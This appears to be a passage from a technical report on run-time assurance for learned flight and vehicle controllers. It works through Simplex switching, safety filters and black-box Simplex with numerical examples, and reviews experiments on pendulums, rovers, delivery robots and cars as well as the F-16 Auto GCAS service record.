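In another hypothetical example, an aircraft faster than the pipeline drone descends at 20 metres per second towards the same 50-metre floor, with a backup that can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to level off, so a simple monitor would switch to the backup at 40 metres above the floor. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) uses the same formula for a ground rover that has to stop before it hits an obstacle.

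But the backup takes time to act. Suppose sensor processing takes 0.2 seconds, the monitor's decision 0.1 and the control surfaces' response 0.25. The monitor runs only every 0.05 seconds, so it may detect the problem up to 0.05 seconds late, bringing the total delay to as much as 0.6 seconds. During that time the policy is still in control and may be accelerating the descent by up to 3 metres per second squared. The height reading may also be 5 metres too high.

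| Reason for needing height | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Descent during the delay | 20 × 0.6 | 12.0 |
| Extra descent because the policy speeds up | ½ × 3 × 0.6² | 0.5 |
| Braking from the new speed of 21.8 m/s | 21.8²/(2 × 5) | 47.5 |
| Error in the height reading | | 5.0 |
| Total | | 65.1 |

The monitor must therefore switch at about 65 metres above the floor. If it waited until the reading was 40 metres, the aircraft could sink 25 metres below the floor, which would leave it half its intended clearance from the ground.

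The rule is the same as in the proof, except that the monitor must now check whether the aircraft will be in the safe set when the backup takes effect, assuming the worst the policy could do until then. For designers who can't work this out by hand, Phan and colleagues list other ways to set the switching condition. Designers can shrink the safe set by the greatest distance the state could move in one step, simulate one step ahead if the motion is predictable, or calculate every state the machine could reach in that step.

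Small errors in the assumptions have large effects. If the true descent speed is 21 metres per second instead of 20, the aircraft needs 5 more metres. If the backup can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, it needs 12 more metres. The threshold also has to depend on speed. At 5 metres per second the same calculation gives 13 metres, so a fixed threshold of 65 metres would interrupt many safe, slow descents.

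Any added margin means more false alarms, in which the backup takes over from a policy that was about to level off anyway. Hobbs and colleagues explain that designers of the F-16's ground-collision system kept false alarms very rare because pilots would otherwise turn the system off. An uncrewed aircraft has no pilot on board to do that. The pipeline operator loses part of an inspection to a false alarm but may lose the aircraft to a missed alarm, so a designer can reasonably accept more false alarms than a fighter pilot would.

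### Filtering commands instead of switching

A safety filter keeps the policy in place and changes a command only when it is unsafe, and then by as little as possible. Hobbs and colleagues call this method active set invariance filtering.

For the descending aircraft, let b be the margin from the earlier proof:

b = z − v²/(2a).

Let u now be the rate at which the descent speed changes, so a positive u means a steepening descent. While the aircraft descends, the height falls at v and the braking distance grows at vu/a, so b changes at the rate −v − vu/a. The filter enforces the barrier condition from the previous section in its simplest form, so b may shrink only in proportion to what is left of it:

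−v − vu/a ≥ −γb,

where γ sets how fast the aircraft may use up its margin. Solving for u gives

u ≤ a(γb/v − 1).

The filter compares this limit with the policy's command and passes on the smaller of the two. With a = 5, v = 20 and γ = 0.5 per second, and ignoring delay and measurement error, the limits are:

| Height above the floor | Margin b | Limit on u | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 60 m | +2.5 m/s² | The descent may steepen slightly |
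| 80 m | 40 m | 0 | The descent may not steepen |
| 60 m | 20 m | −2.5 m/s² | The aircraft must brake at half strength |
| 40 m | 0 | −5 m/s² | The aircraft must brake at full strength |

At 100 metres, the filter would reduce a command of +3 to +2.5 and pass on a command of −1 unchanged. If the policy keeps commanding the steepest descent, b halves about every 1.4 seconds but never reaches zero. An aircraft with the filter would normally slow long before reaching 40 metres.

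The filter intervenes earlier but more gently than the switch, which with no delay would not act until 40 metres. The designer can raise γ to make the filter intervene later, but the braking is then more abrupt. With γ = 2, the policy could hold a descent of 20 metres per second down to 50 metres instead of 80. Hobbs and colleagues derive the same constraint, with a = 1, for a car driving towards a wall.

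A filter must also be able to find an acceptable command. This one can whenever b is zero or more, because full braking then satisfies the limit. But if a gust pushes the aircraft down to 36 metres at the same speed, b is −4 and the filter requires braking of 5.5 metres per second squared, which is more than the aircraft can produce. Hobbs and colleagues therefore recommend keeping a backup controller for cases where the filter finds no solution.

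Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) make this possibility their main criticism of filters in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*. The criticism is weak when there is one limit and a proof like the one above, but stronger when several limits apply at once. For example, the floor might require braking of at least 2.5 metres per second squared while stall protection allows at most 2, so no command satisfies both. A designer would have to prove that the limits do not conflict anywhere in the ODD.

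### Simulating the backup in flight

Both the switch and the filter need a formula for the safe set. The height example has one because its motion is simple. For an aircraft with a dozen state variables, engineers may be able to calculate only a small part of the safe set, and a monitor that uses only that part would interrupt the policy far too often.

The monitor can instead simulate the backup during the flight, starting from the state it predicts the policy's command would produce. It accepts the command if the whole simulated recovery stays in the allowed set and ends in a small region that engineers have already proved safe, such as level flight well above the terrain. For the descending aircraft, a recovery from 21.8 metres per second takes 4.4 seconds, or 88 simulated steps for each decision, which takes very little computing. Hobbs and colleagues note that predictions get less accurate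 the further ahead they go, so a long recovery needs a wide margin.

Mehmood and colleagues extend this approach with black-box Simplex, in which the backup doesn't need to be trustworthy either. At each step, the backup proposes a complete list of commands that begins with the policy's command and ends in a state that stays safe forever. The monitor checks this plan by simulation and, if it is safe, stores it and carries out the first command. If the plan is unsafe or the check takes too long, the monitor continues with the plan it stored earlier. Since the monitor replaces a safe plan only with another safe plan, the aircraft always has one if it had one at the start. The proof is the same induction as before, with a stored plan in place of the safe set.

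An F-16 study demonstrated this in simulation, using neural networks from the ACAS Xu research as the backup. The networks come from the same early prototype in which Bak and Tran found collisions, so they are a fair test of an untrusted backup. However, the safety claim depends on the simulation being right, because the study simulated a single future for each plan, without wind or sensor noise.

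A stored plan also can't react to a gust the way a working backup controller can, because it is a fixed list of commands. When Mehmood and colleagues allowed for uncertainty in a test with seven ground robots, the range of possible positions widened as the plan went on.

The computing load can also be heavy. Checking the seven robots' plans with uncertainty included took about 2 milliseconds on a laptop, but the F-16 simulation ran only about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft. If computing time grows in proportion to the number of aircraft, simulating one minute of flight for fifteen of them would take about 16 seconds, much longer than the two seconds between new commands in the study. The aircraft would stay safe on their stored plans while the monitor finished, but the policies would have little control.

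### Giving control back

Early versions of Simplex left the backup in control for the rest of the flight, which would end the pipeline inspection at the first doubtful command. But if the policy regains control as soon as the aircraft is safe again, the two controllers can keep switching near the edge of the safe set. The policy steepens the descent, the backup brakes for one step, and the policy takes over and steepens the descent again. At twenty decisions a second, control could switch many times a second. Engineers call this chattering, and it wears out the actuators.

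The usual remedy is to make the condition for returning control stricter than the one for taking it away. Phan and colleagues return control either when the state is a set distance from the switching boundary or when simulating the policy for some time ahead shows that it would not trigger the monitor again. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) describes blending the two controllers' commands with changing weights. The safe-set proof doesn't automatically cover a blend. An equal blend of the policy's +3 and the backup's −5 is −1, which is far too little braking at the edge of the safe set, so the monitor would have to check the blended command.

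Phan and colleagues' own design, Neural Simplex, is also meant to reduce switches to the backup by retraining the policy during the flight. While the backup is in control, the network keeps proposing commands, but they are not carried out. A training program simulates each one, penalises those that would have taken the aircraft out of the safe set, and adjusts the network's weights. The safety proof still holds because it allows for any policy. But EASA's proposed framework rules out this kind of learning in service for now. An operator could get much of the benefit by recording the rejected commands and retraining on the ground.

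| Design | What must be trusted | Computing load | Conservatism | Chattering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex switching with a calculated safe set | Safe set, model, monitor, switch and backup | Very low | High if engineers can calculate only part of the safe set | Likely unless the return condition is stricter |
| Simulating the backup ahead | Simulation model, monitor, switch, backup and a small final safe region | One simulated recovery per decision | Lower, but long recoveries need wide margins | As for Simplex switching |
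| Safety filter | Margin formula, model and the program that solves for the command | Low for one limit, higher for many | Intervenes early; γ adjusts how early | Little, because the changes are gradual |
| Black-box Simplex | Simulation model, monitor and the first stored plan | Highest when many vehicles or uncertainties are involved | Depends on how good the backup's plans are | Possible, since control can return at the next step |
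| Neural Simplex | As for Simplex switching, plus separation from the training program | Simplex plus training on board | As for Simplex at first, then fewer interventions if training works | Reduced by a stricter return condition |

For an aircraft as simple as the pipeline drone, switching with a calculated safe set seems the best choice. It needs the least code, and an engineer can check the whole argument on paper. A filter would interrupt inspections less abruptly, and its formula is nearly as short. Black-box Simplex makes more sense when nobody can write a provably safe backup, such as when many aircraft must avoid one another.

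Real aircraft also face several hazards at once, and their backups can disagree. Hobbs and colleagues describe a modular design that deals with the most urgent danger first. If an aircraft is about to hit the ground and cross a geofence, it avoids the ground, even though it may then cross the geofence. A single integrated monitor could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it would cost more to develop and verify. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes a design in which each component has a contract stating what it assumes about the others and what it guarantees in return, and monitors enforce these contracts.

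### What happens to the policy's assurance level

Peterson and colleagues assign a high assurance level to the backup, the monitor and the switch, and a lower level or none to the complex controller. For certification purposes, the backup is the primary system, even if it rarely controls the aircraft. They compare this with an FAA example of an aircraft that normally uses electronic brakes because they perform better. Its mechanical brakes count as primary because only they meet all the requirements.

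This would help the pipeline team a great deal, because the network might then need only DAL D, and Dmitriev and colleagues found that a network can meet every objective at that level.

The policy still affects the risk, however, because no protection works every time. The crash rate is roughly

(times per hour that the policy needs rescuing) × (chance that a rescue fails).

Suppose a rescue fails once in a million attempts. If the policy needs rescuing once every ten hours, the aircraft crashes at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, a hundred times the target for a catastrophic failure. If it needs rescuing once in a thousand hours, the rate falls to 10⁻⁹. The pipeline operator's twenty aircraft could demonstrate that lower rescue rate in 3,000 hours, or about five weeks, if no rescue was needed in that time. Testing therefore becomes useful again, because the rate it has to support for the policy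 is no longer too low to demonstrate.

The multiplication is valid only if the failures have separate causes. If a faulty altimeter both sends the policy into a descent and keeps the monitor from detecting it, the rescue will fail whenever it is needed. Hobbs and colleagues say that RTA should add to confidence in the main controller, not substitute for it. ASTM likewise warned in its 2017 edition that repeated rescues in one mission may mean that the complex function is not working properly.

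Regulators may not accept the lower level. EASA does not allow lowering a network's level merely because the network is part of a larger system. That rule might not apply here, since the rest of the system can overrule the network, but it is unclear whether EASA would accept that distinction for a catastrophic failure condition.

RTA saves little work on the first certification. For their automated landing system, Peterson and colleagues counted 880 software assurance activities by the usual process and 848 with RTA, a saving of under 4%. At a higher level of confidence, the figures were 1,024 and 983. The applicant does less work on the complex controller but has to develop the monitor and the switch. The counts give every activity equal weight, although Peterson and colleagues expect defining the monitor's boundaries to take substantial effort.

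This approach saves more work when the controller is updated. If the team changes only the complex controller, it doesn't have to verify the monitor again, and Peterson and colleagues estimate that the number of activities could fall by up to a factor of seven. This suits a learned policy because retraining can change every weight at once. The team would still have to check that the new network doesn't trigger the backup more often than the old one did.

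Their example doesn't apply directly to an aircraft out of contact, because the backup was a less automated mode operated by a highly trained pilot. Without a pilot, the backup has to complete the recovery by itself, which makes it a larger program with more to verify.

### Filters and the military airworthiness criteria

The US military certifies aircraft against MIL-HDBK-516C, a handbook of airworthiness criteria that was not written with safety filters in mind. *Bridging the Gap* (Rowanhill, Hocking et al., 2023) examined whether a neural network with a safety filter could satisfy it. The paper reviewed the criteria in sections 14 and 15 that apply to autonomous control, looking for any that a network could not reasonably be shown to meet using the handbook's own verification methods.

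They found two criteria, 14.3.3 and 15.2.3. The first calls for the applicant to evaluate the software to eliminate hazardous events, and the second calls for a plan that verifies every function of the system. Nobody can verify a complex network's behaviour completely, so they proposed a safety argument that relies on the filter. The usual argument is that the aircraft is safe because the controller and the vehicle each have certain verified properties. The new argument requires less of the controller and adds verified properties of the filter.

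The paper's argument is a tree of claims, with evidence supporting the lowest ones. The top claim is that the combined system is safe even when the network's command is not. The claims below it are that every command passes through the filter, that the filter's algorithm is reliable and fast enough, and that the margin formulas are correct and can all be satisfied together. For the formulas alone, the applicant needs reviewed models of the vehicle, limits on the disturbances, known delays, the mathematical derivation, and simulations of unusual cases. The paper reports 51 pieces of evidence in total, although its own breakdown by type adds up to a few more.

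By this analysis, the filter fully deals with the difficulty in 15.2.3 but only partly with the one in 14.3.3, because it eliminates only the hazards its limits describe. A height filter on the pipeline aircraft would help show that the network can't cause a collision with the ground, but it would provide no evidence that the network won't drain the battery by climbing and descending all day.

The study concerns an abstract design, and no military authority has ruled on its argument. It leaves out most of the handbook, including sections 4 and 6 on systems and control behaviour, which it describes as important. But it does give an applicant a specific list of evidence to collect, most of which is ordinary engineering analysis that doesn't involve the network's weights.

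### When run-time assurance is the wrong choice

Hobbs and colleagues favour RTA, but they advise leaving it out if a simple controller can do the job, if tests or exhaustive analysis can give enough confidence in the main controller, or if the system is critical to neither safety nor the mission. RTA adds cost, components that can fail, evidence to produce and ways for an attacker to get in.

The pipeline aircraft may fail this test. A conventional program could probably hold a height above terrain well enough, and the 353-weight network is small enough that engineers could run it on every combination of rounded inputs. An aircraft that steers by camera would be a much better candidate, because nobody can write a simple program for the job or test every image.

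But the camera also makes the monitor harder to build. If only a neural network can locate the obstacle, the monitor has to rely on that network or another one, which then has to be assured itself. RTA works best when the task is complicated but the danger is simple to measure, as when an aircraft follows a pipeline by camera and the monitor uses a radar altimeter to enforce a minimum height. It is less suited to avoiding unlit wires that only the camera can detect.

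RTA also requires a safe backup for the monitor to switch to. An aircraft that has already lost most of its lift may have no manoeuvre that keeps it in any safe set.

### Beside DO-178C

DO-178C still applies with RTA, but RTA changes which software has to meet the difficult objectives. The table applies to a function that needs DAL A and a learned policy that the regulator has accepted at DAL D.

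| DO-178C evidence | Monitor, switch, input checks and backup | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| High-level requirements and tests against them | Required | Remains |
| Low-level requirements and tracing to code | Required | No longer required |
| Structural coverage, including MC/DC | Required | No longer required |
| Review by someone other than the author | Required for many objectives | No longer required |
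| Configuration management and quality assurance | Required | Remains |
| Proof that other software can't disturb it | Required | Not needed for its own protection |

Run-time assurance shifts the objectives that a network can't usefully satisfy to ordinary programs that can. The objectives that still apply to the policy are those that provide information about a network, such as those that establish whether it passes its tests and which version is flying.

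The last row is the most likely to cause trouble because the policy has less assurance than the components around it. The applicant must therefore assume it may crash, loop for ever or fill the memory. Mehmood and colleagues suggest running untrusted controllers on their own hardware and setting a time limit on their outputs. On a shared multicore processor, the applicant would also have to deal with the interference between cores described earlier.

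RTA still depends, as DO-178C does, on correct system requirements, including the monitor's boundary. Peterson and colleagues call for more research on how to show that a boundary is correct. Mistakes are easy to make, and the RTA literature contains examples. One of the switching conditions printed in Hobbs and colleagues' article is reversed, so it puts the backup in control when the aircraft is well inside the safe set and leaves the policy in control near the edge. The condition is correct in the algorithm later in the article. Phan and colleagues' formula for returning control to the policy uses the distance to the farthest state that would trigger the monitor, when it should use the nearest. Taken literally, the formula could return control to a policy that was still commanding a dive.

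If either formula became a requirement, code reviews and coverage analysis would not catch the mistake. A closed-loop simulation with a deliberately bad policy would expose it within seconds, so a team should run one before writing the monitor's software.

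## Experiments and service records of monitors with backups

The safe-set proof shows that a monitor and a backup keep a machine safe as long as the proof's assumptions are true. Experiments and service records help show how often those assumptions are true on real machines.

### What to count

Run-time assurance can fail in three ways. The monitor can miss a danger and leave the learned policy in control for too long. It can switch to the backup in time, but the backup can fail to recover the aircraft. Or it can switch to the backup when nothing is wrong.

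Suppose the pipeline policy issues an unsafe command once per 1,000 hours and the target is 10⁻⁷ accidents per hour. Engineers use the term "demand" for each occasion when the monitor and backup must prevent an accident. The monitor and backup together may fail on at most one demand in 10,000, because 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷. Both missed dangers and failed recoveries count as failures. By the 3/n rule, about 30,000 demands without a failure would support this limit with 95% confidence.

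Waiting for 30,000 demands in ordinary flying would take 30 million hours, as long as testing the whole aircraft against the 10⁻⁷ target. Engineers can save time only by triggering the demands deliberately. If they replace the policy's output with a dive command and each trial takes two minutes, 30,000 trials take 1,000 flight hours. Twenty aircraft flying four hours a day would finish in less than two weeks.

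But the trials have to resemble real demands. Suppose 1% of the unsafe commands come from an altimeter fault that also blinds the monitor. This fault alone causes accidents at a rate of 10⁻³ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵ per hour, a hundred times the target, even if the monitor and backup handle every other case perfectly. In general, the accident rate is

r[c + (1 − c)q],

where r is the rate of unsafe commands, c is the share whose cause also disables the protection, and q is the chance that the protection fails on any other demand. Improving the monitor lowers q but does nothing about c. Engineers who inject dive commands into aircraft with working altimeters could complete all 30,000 trials without a failure and never encounter the fault. They would need to inject sensor faults too.

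Needless fallbacks can also add up quickly. A monitor that runs twenty times a second makes 72,000 decisions an hour, so one false alarm per million decisions causes a fallback every 14 hours, or about six a day across the fleet. Needless fallbacks are hard to identify because engineers have to work out what the policy would have done if the monitor had not intervened.

### Machines whose state is easy to measure

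An inverted pendulum is a common test for control software because it falls over within moments if the controller makes a mistake. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, balanced one with a network of 769 weights trained in simulation. The pendulum is attached to the end of a motor-driven arm, and two angles and their rates of change fully describe the system's state. Encoders, sensors that read the angle of a shaft directly, measure both angles 16,000 times a second.

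The monitor calculates an instability index, xᵀPx, where x is the pendulum's state and P is a fixed matrix. The index is zero when the pendulum is balanced, and the backup can recover from any state where the index is below 1. The monitor transfers control from the network to the backup when the index reaches 1 and returns it only when the index falls below 0.1, which prevents rapid switching. When an experimenter pushed the pendulum hard, the network drove it towards falling, so the monitor switched to the backup, which brought the pendulum upright again.

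The proof for the switching rule requires the monitor to predict the next state before it accepts a command, but this monitor checks only the current state. Nesti and colleagues explain that a bad command could carry the pendulum beyond recovery in a single step. They left out the prediction because time and computing were tightly limited and because the calculated safe set is much smaller than the true one. The omission never caused a failure in their experiments. They also simulated states along the edge of the safe set, varying the model's parameters by 5%, and the backup recovered from every state tested. This is reasonable engineering evidence, but the safety argument relies partly on a margin of unknown size instead of a proof.

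The network and the monitor shared one chip, and software called a hypervisor kept them apart. In 10,000 measurements, the slowest round trip to the network took 3.976 milliseconds, against a deadline of 4 milliseconds. A late answer would not be dangerous here, because the monitor also switches to the backup when it finds no fresh command. It would cause a needless switch, however, and with a margin of only 24 microseconds, some of these seem likely in longer use.

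The most informative experiment on missed dangers concerns a delivery robot that has to stay within 1 metre of its planned path along a pavement. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) gave the robot two backup controllers. One drives at 1 metre per second and can recover from more states, while the other drives at 1.5 and usually recovers sooner. Before the robot runs, a program spends about 100 minutes per backup calculating which states that backup can recover from on bends of each sharpness. During the run, the monitor checks the bends ahead, predicts where the main controller's command would take the robot, and accepts the command if at least one backup could recover from there. After a takeover, the monitor can switch from the slower backup to the faster one.

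The first tests used a simulator whose equations matched those in the proof. In 4,000 runs, the experimenters reversed the main controller's steering for three seconds. The monitor looked one control step (0.05 seconds) ahead, and the robot never strayed more than 0.982 metres from the path. Having two backups let the monitor wait slightly longer before taking over. On average, it took over when the robot was 0.44 metres off the path, compared with 0.41 metres with only the slower backup and 0.39 metres with only the faster one.

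The same monitor failed badly on the real robot. These are the combined results for three circular paths and three choices of backup (each one alone, and both together):

| How far ahead the monitor looked | Takeovers | Times the robot went beyond 1 metre | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds | 48 | 27 | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 seconds | 58 | 36 | 2.31 m |
| 0.5 seconds | 129 | 3 | 1.11 m |
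| 0.75 seconds | 70 | 0 | 0.68 m |

The proof assumed that the robot turns exactly as commanded. Real wheels slip and motors take time to respond, so by the time the monitor with the short lookahead acted, the robot was often already beyond recovery. A more detailed simulator, with wheel slip and noisy sensors, had predicted the problem fairly well, showing deviations of up to 3.3 metres with the shortest lookahead and none above 1 metre with a lookahead of 0.5 seconds. However, the real robot still failed three times at 0.5 seconds, each time with both backups available. Jäger and colleagues traced these failures to switches to the faster backup during a recovery. With either backup alone, there were no violations at that setting. Adding the second backup therefore made the protection less reliable at 0.5 seconds, although it had improved the results in the ideal simulation.

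Looking 0.75 seconds ahead seems to solve the problem, but the experimenters found that figure by trial and error. Seventy takeovers without a violation support an upper bound of about 4% on the chance of failure per demand. That is 400 times the limit of one in 10,000 that the pipeline aircraft would need. The paper also doesn't describe an independent position reference for the real runs. If the experimenters measured deviations with the robot's own position estimate, an error in that estimate would have affected both the monitor and the score.

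Only the last test involved a learned policy, a network trained to imitate a person driving the robot manually. With a 0.6-second lookahead, it completed three runs of an urban track. Jäger and colleagues excluded takeovers at the start and end of the track, which they attributed to discontinuities in the path. Apart from those, the monitor took over once per run on average, always at the final sharp bend and for about a second at most. The robot stayed within 0.42 metres of its path. The result is encouraging for three runs, but it doesn't show whether the network would have managed the bend without the monitor, so any of the takeovers may have been unnecessary.

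The monitor estimates how sharply the path bends from a series of points along it, and changing the number of points can reduce one kind of error while increasing the other. With few points, noise can make a gentle bend look sharp, which causes needless takeovers. Using more points smooths the estimate but can understate a sudden bend, so the monitor may classify an impossible recovery as possible. Jäger and colleagues chose the smoother estimate for the real robot.

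The monitor took 0.028 milliseconds per decision on average, but the slowest of 81,749 decisions took 4.13 milliseconds, nearly 150 times as long. That still left plenty of time in a 50-millisecond control period. Jäger and colleagues call for a formal timing analysis to explain the difference.

### Machines that have to look around them

A pendulum's monitor needs only the pendulum's angles, while a vehicle's monitor usually also has to detect something outside the vehicle, such as a wall or the edge of a runway.

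Nesti and colleagues' second machine was a four-wheeled rover that drove along a 20-metre corridor. Its network, trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator, receives three distances from a LiDAR (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) and outputs a speed and a turning rate. The monitor uses the same three distances. As the rover nears a wall or obstacle, the monitor limits its speed to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1, and finally stops it until a person approves a restart, a step that an aircraft out of contact could not use.

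The experimenters tested the rover in three dangerous situations. They commanded it to drive toward a wall at its top speed of about 3 metres per second, and it stopped in time. They threw a cardboard box in front of it, and the monitor triggered a stop within one LiDAR scan, or 100 milliseconds. They also simulated an attacker who doubled the network's speed commands. The network had never driven that fast, so the rover began to weave. The monitor slowed it in the bends, and the rover reached the end of the corridor without an emergency stop.

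These tests did not cover the side walls at full speed. Nesti and colleagues kept the side zones small because larger ones would have caused many needless stops in a corridor 2 metres wide. They considered this acceptable partly because the network's output can't exceed 1 metre per second. The safety of the side zones therefore depends on a limit in the untrusted controller, which the simulated attack removed. The rover survived the attack, but one successful run is weak evidence that the side zones are safe without that limit.

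The rover is also a real example of the common-cause problem, because a LiDAR fault that made a wall look farther away would give both the network and the monitor wrong distances. None of the experiments included such a fault.

Collins Aerospace's taxiing demonstration used more varied sensors. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes a network that estimates from camera images how far an aircraft is from the centreline of a runway or taxiway, so that a controller can steer. The design follows ASTM F3269. Three monitors estimate the same distance by conventional methods:

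- The preferred one adds up velocity readings from GPS. A sideways error of 0.05 metres per second would grow to 3 metres in a minute, so the system corrects the position from the camera.
- The second looks for the painted line in the image with ordinary edge and pattern detection. It takes over if GPS is unavailable or less accurate.
- The third adds up acceleration readings, starting from the last good estimate, if the other two are unavailable.

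A fourth monitor checks whether the current image resembles the training data. The system uses it only to help decide when to resume after an intervention, so the network's apparent confidence can't cancel a warning from the other monitors.

The system can leave the aircraft at normal speed, slow it down or stop it, depending on where the aircraft is now and where it would come to rest. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to correct its estimate, which avoids some unnecessary stops on the runway.

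To create situations where the monitors would be needed, the team deliberately trained the network badly. One version learned only from morning images and steered at four in the afternoon, and another learned only from afternoon images and steered at noon. In the examples Cofer shows, the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. This is a better test than injecting random commands, because the errors came from a plausible training mistake. However, Cofer doesn't report the number of trials, missed dangers or needless stops, so the demonstration shows that the design can work but not how often. The backup was also to stop, which is safe for an aircraft on the ground but isn't an option for the pipeline aircraft in flight.

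Road vehicles need a monitor for perception itself, because the network may fail to detect an obstacle. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier design, Perception Simplex, in which a conventional program searches LiDAR data for obstacles. The program is guaranteed to detect an obstacle at distance x if the obstacle's height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. If k is 0.01 and b is 0.2 metres, the program detects any obstacle at least half a metre tall within 30 metres, so the car must drive slowly enough to stop in that distance. With braking of 6 metres per second squared, its maximum speed is about 19 metres per second, ignoring delays.

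Perception Simplex stops too often because it can't determine which lane an obstacle is in. Synergistic Simplex gives the monitor the lane boundaries found by the driving network. The monitor brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores obstacles elsewhere.

Bansal and colleagues tested an unprotected driving network and two protected systems, Perception Simplex and Synergistic Simplex, in a simulator. Each ran ten times in each of two situations. To imitate a network that misses a parked obstacle, the researchers recorded the network's commands on an empty road and replayed them with the obstacle present. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the unprotected network crashed in all ten runs and the protected systems never crashed. When it was in the next lane, no system crashed, but Perception Simplex finished only one run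 because it stopped for the harmless obstacle in the other nine. Synergistic Simplex finished seven of its ten runs. Both took about 15 seconds when they finished, compared with 10.5 for the unprotected network.

They also tested the reverse link in a different simulator, where the monitor sent the car's planner the location of the missed obstacle instead of braking at once, so the planner could look for a route around it. The car completed 29 of 39 runs. It succeeded when the planner began to change lanes before the car reached the braking zone.

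A monitor that uses a network's output conflicts with the usual rule that trusted components must not depend on untrusted ones. Bansal and colleagues argue that this is acceptable if the function the monitor uses neither feeds the guarded function nor depends on it. Lane detection meets this condition because the obstacle detector doesn't use the lane boundaries. The guarantee still holds if only obstacle detection fails, and a car with faulty lane detection would be in danger anyway.

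If lane and obstacle detection fail together, the borrowed information does add risk. Let f₁ be the chance that a lane fault leads the planner into an unsafe action, f₂ the same chance for an obstacle fault, and f₃ the chance that the lane fault misleads the monitor. When both faults are present, the chance of an unsafe action is

| System | Chance of an unsafe action | With f₁ = 0.2, f₂ = f₃ = 0.5 |
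|---|---|---|
| Network alone | f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ | 0.6 |
| Synergistic Simplex | f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ | 0.4 |
| Perception Simplex | f₁ | 0.2 |

Bansal and colleagues consider this a minor drawback because simultaneous faults are outside the guarantee of either design. How minor it is depends on how often the faults coincide. In their tests, the same network produced both outputs from the same camera and LiDAR data, so glare or a damaged camera could affect both. Their definition of independence rules out a direct path between the two functions, but not a shared cause. They could not have observed this problem in their experiments, because they assumed correct lane detection, working sensors, stationary obstacles, daylight and clear weather.

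The following results give at least a count of failures. They are not a controlled comparison, since the machines and the faults differ.

| Test | What the monitor relied on | Demands | Failures of protection | Needless stops in a separate test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery robot, ideal simulation, 0.05-second lookahead | Exact state and exact model | 4,000 | 0 | Not measured |
| Real delivery robot, 0.05-second lookahead | Estimated state and simplified model | 48 | 27 | Not measured |
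| Real delivery robot, 0.75-second lookahead | Estimated state and simplified model | 70 | 0 | Not measured |
| Simulated car, Perception Simplex | LiDAR | 10 | 0 | 9 of 10 |
| Simulated car, Synergistic Simplex | LiDAR and learned lane detection | 10 | 0 | 3 of 10 |

Good results with the true state evidently don't carry over to a real machine without extra margin. Learned perception reduced needless stops in the car, but ten runs without a crash rule out only crash rates above 26%, even if the runs were independent. More importantly, none of these monitors relied on a neural network to detect danger. The rover and the car used LiDAR to find obstacles, and the taxiing monitors used conventional methods. The results therefore provide almost no evidence about a monitor that relies on learned perception alone, such as one for an aircraft that must detect unlit wires by camera.

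### The service record of Auto GCAS

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has protected aircraft in daily service since late 2014. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the system uses the aircraft's position, its performance and a digital terrain map to determine whether a collision is imminent. If one is, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. The pilot doesn't have to act, but can override it.

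This is the method of simulating the backup ahead, with a pilot in place of the learned policy. Hook and Skoog's *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17* describes how the system predicts its possible escape paths, simplifies the terrain ahead into a profile, allows for uncertainty in both, and calculates how much time is left before it must act. A hypothetical F-16 in a 30-degree dive at 200 metres per second would lose 100 metres if it needed one second to roll level. It would then pull up at five times gravity, following a curve with a radius of about 1,000 metres, and lose roughly another 140 metres. The system would have to start the manoeuvre at least 240 metres above the terrain, plus a margin for errors in the map and the navigation.

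The system waits until the last moment because fighter pilots often fly low and dive steeply on purpose. Air Combat Command, which runs the US Air Force's fighter fleet, states that the system should activate only when necessary to prevent a collision. There appears to be no public figure for how often it activates needlessly, so outsiders can't check whether it meets this requirement.

Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s in 12 incidents. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that the company's head in Israel gave the same totals in December 2026, when she announced that Israel would install the system. Before the system entered service, DefenceTalk reported a forecast that it would save 14 aircraft and 10 people over the remaining life of the US F-16 fleet. Lockheed Martin's count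 of people saved already exceeds that forecast.

The saves matter because flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground causes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that the system can prevent 98% of these deaths. The service record is consistent with that figure but can't confirm it. Even if there were no misses, 12 successes would support only an upper bound of 22% on the chance of failure. A system that worked 80% of the time would still have about a 7% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row. At roughly one save a year, collecting 30,000 demands would take about 30,000 years.

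No confirmed miss seems to be public either, though a military operator might not publish one. Some crashes that seem relevant involve aircraft without the system. Taiwan lost an F-16V at sea in January 2026 while it was still waiting for the system, and 自由時報's *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026) reports that the new flight software arrived for testing only in July. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that a US pilot died in the same month as the first save, when the Air Force had only just begun the retrofit. To calculate a miss rate, an analyst would need to know for every crash whether the aircraft had the system, whether the system was working, and whether it could have recovered the aircraft.

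### From a human pilot to a learned policy

The safe-set proof doesn't depend on who or what gives the commands, so some of this record applies to a learned policy. The record shows that a terrain map, a prediction of the escape path and a single well-tested manoeuvre can save a real aircraft when its pilot is unconscious, which is close to the worst case for an untrustworthy controller.

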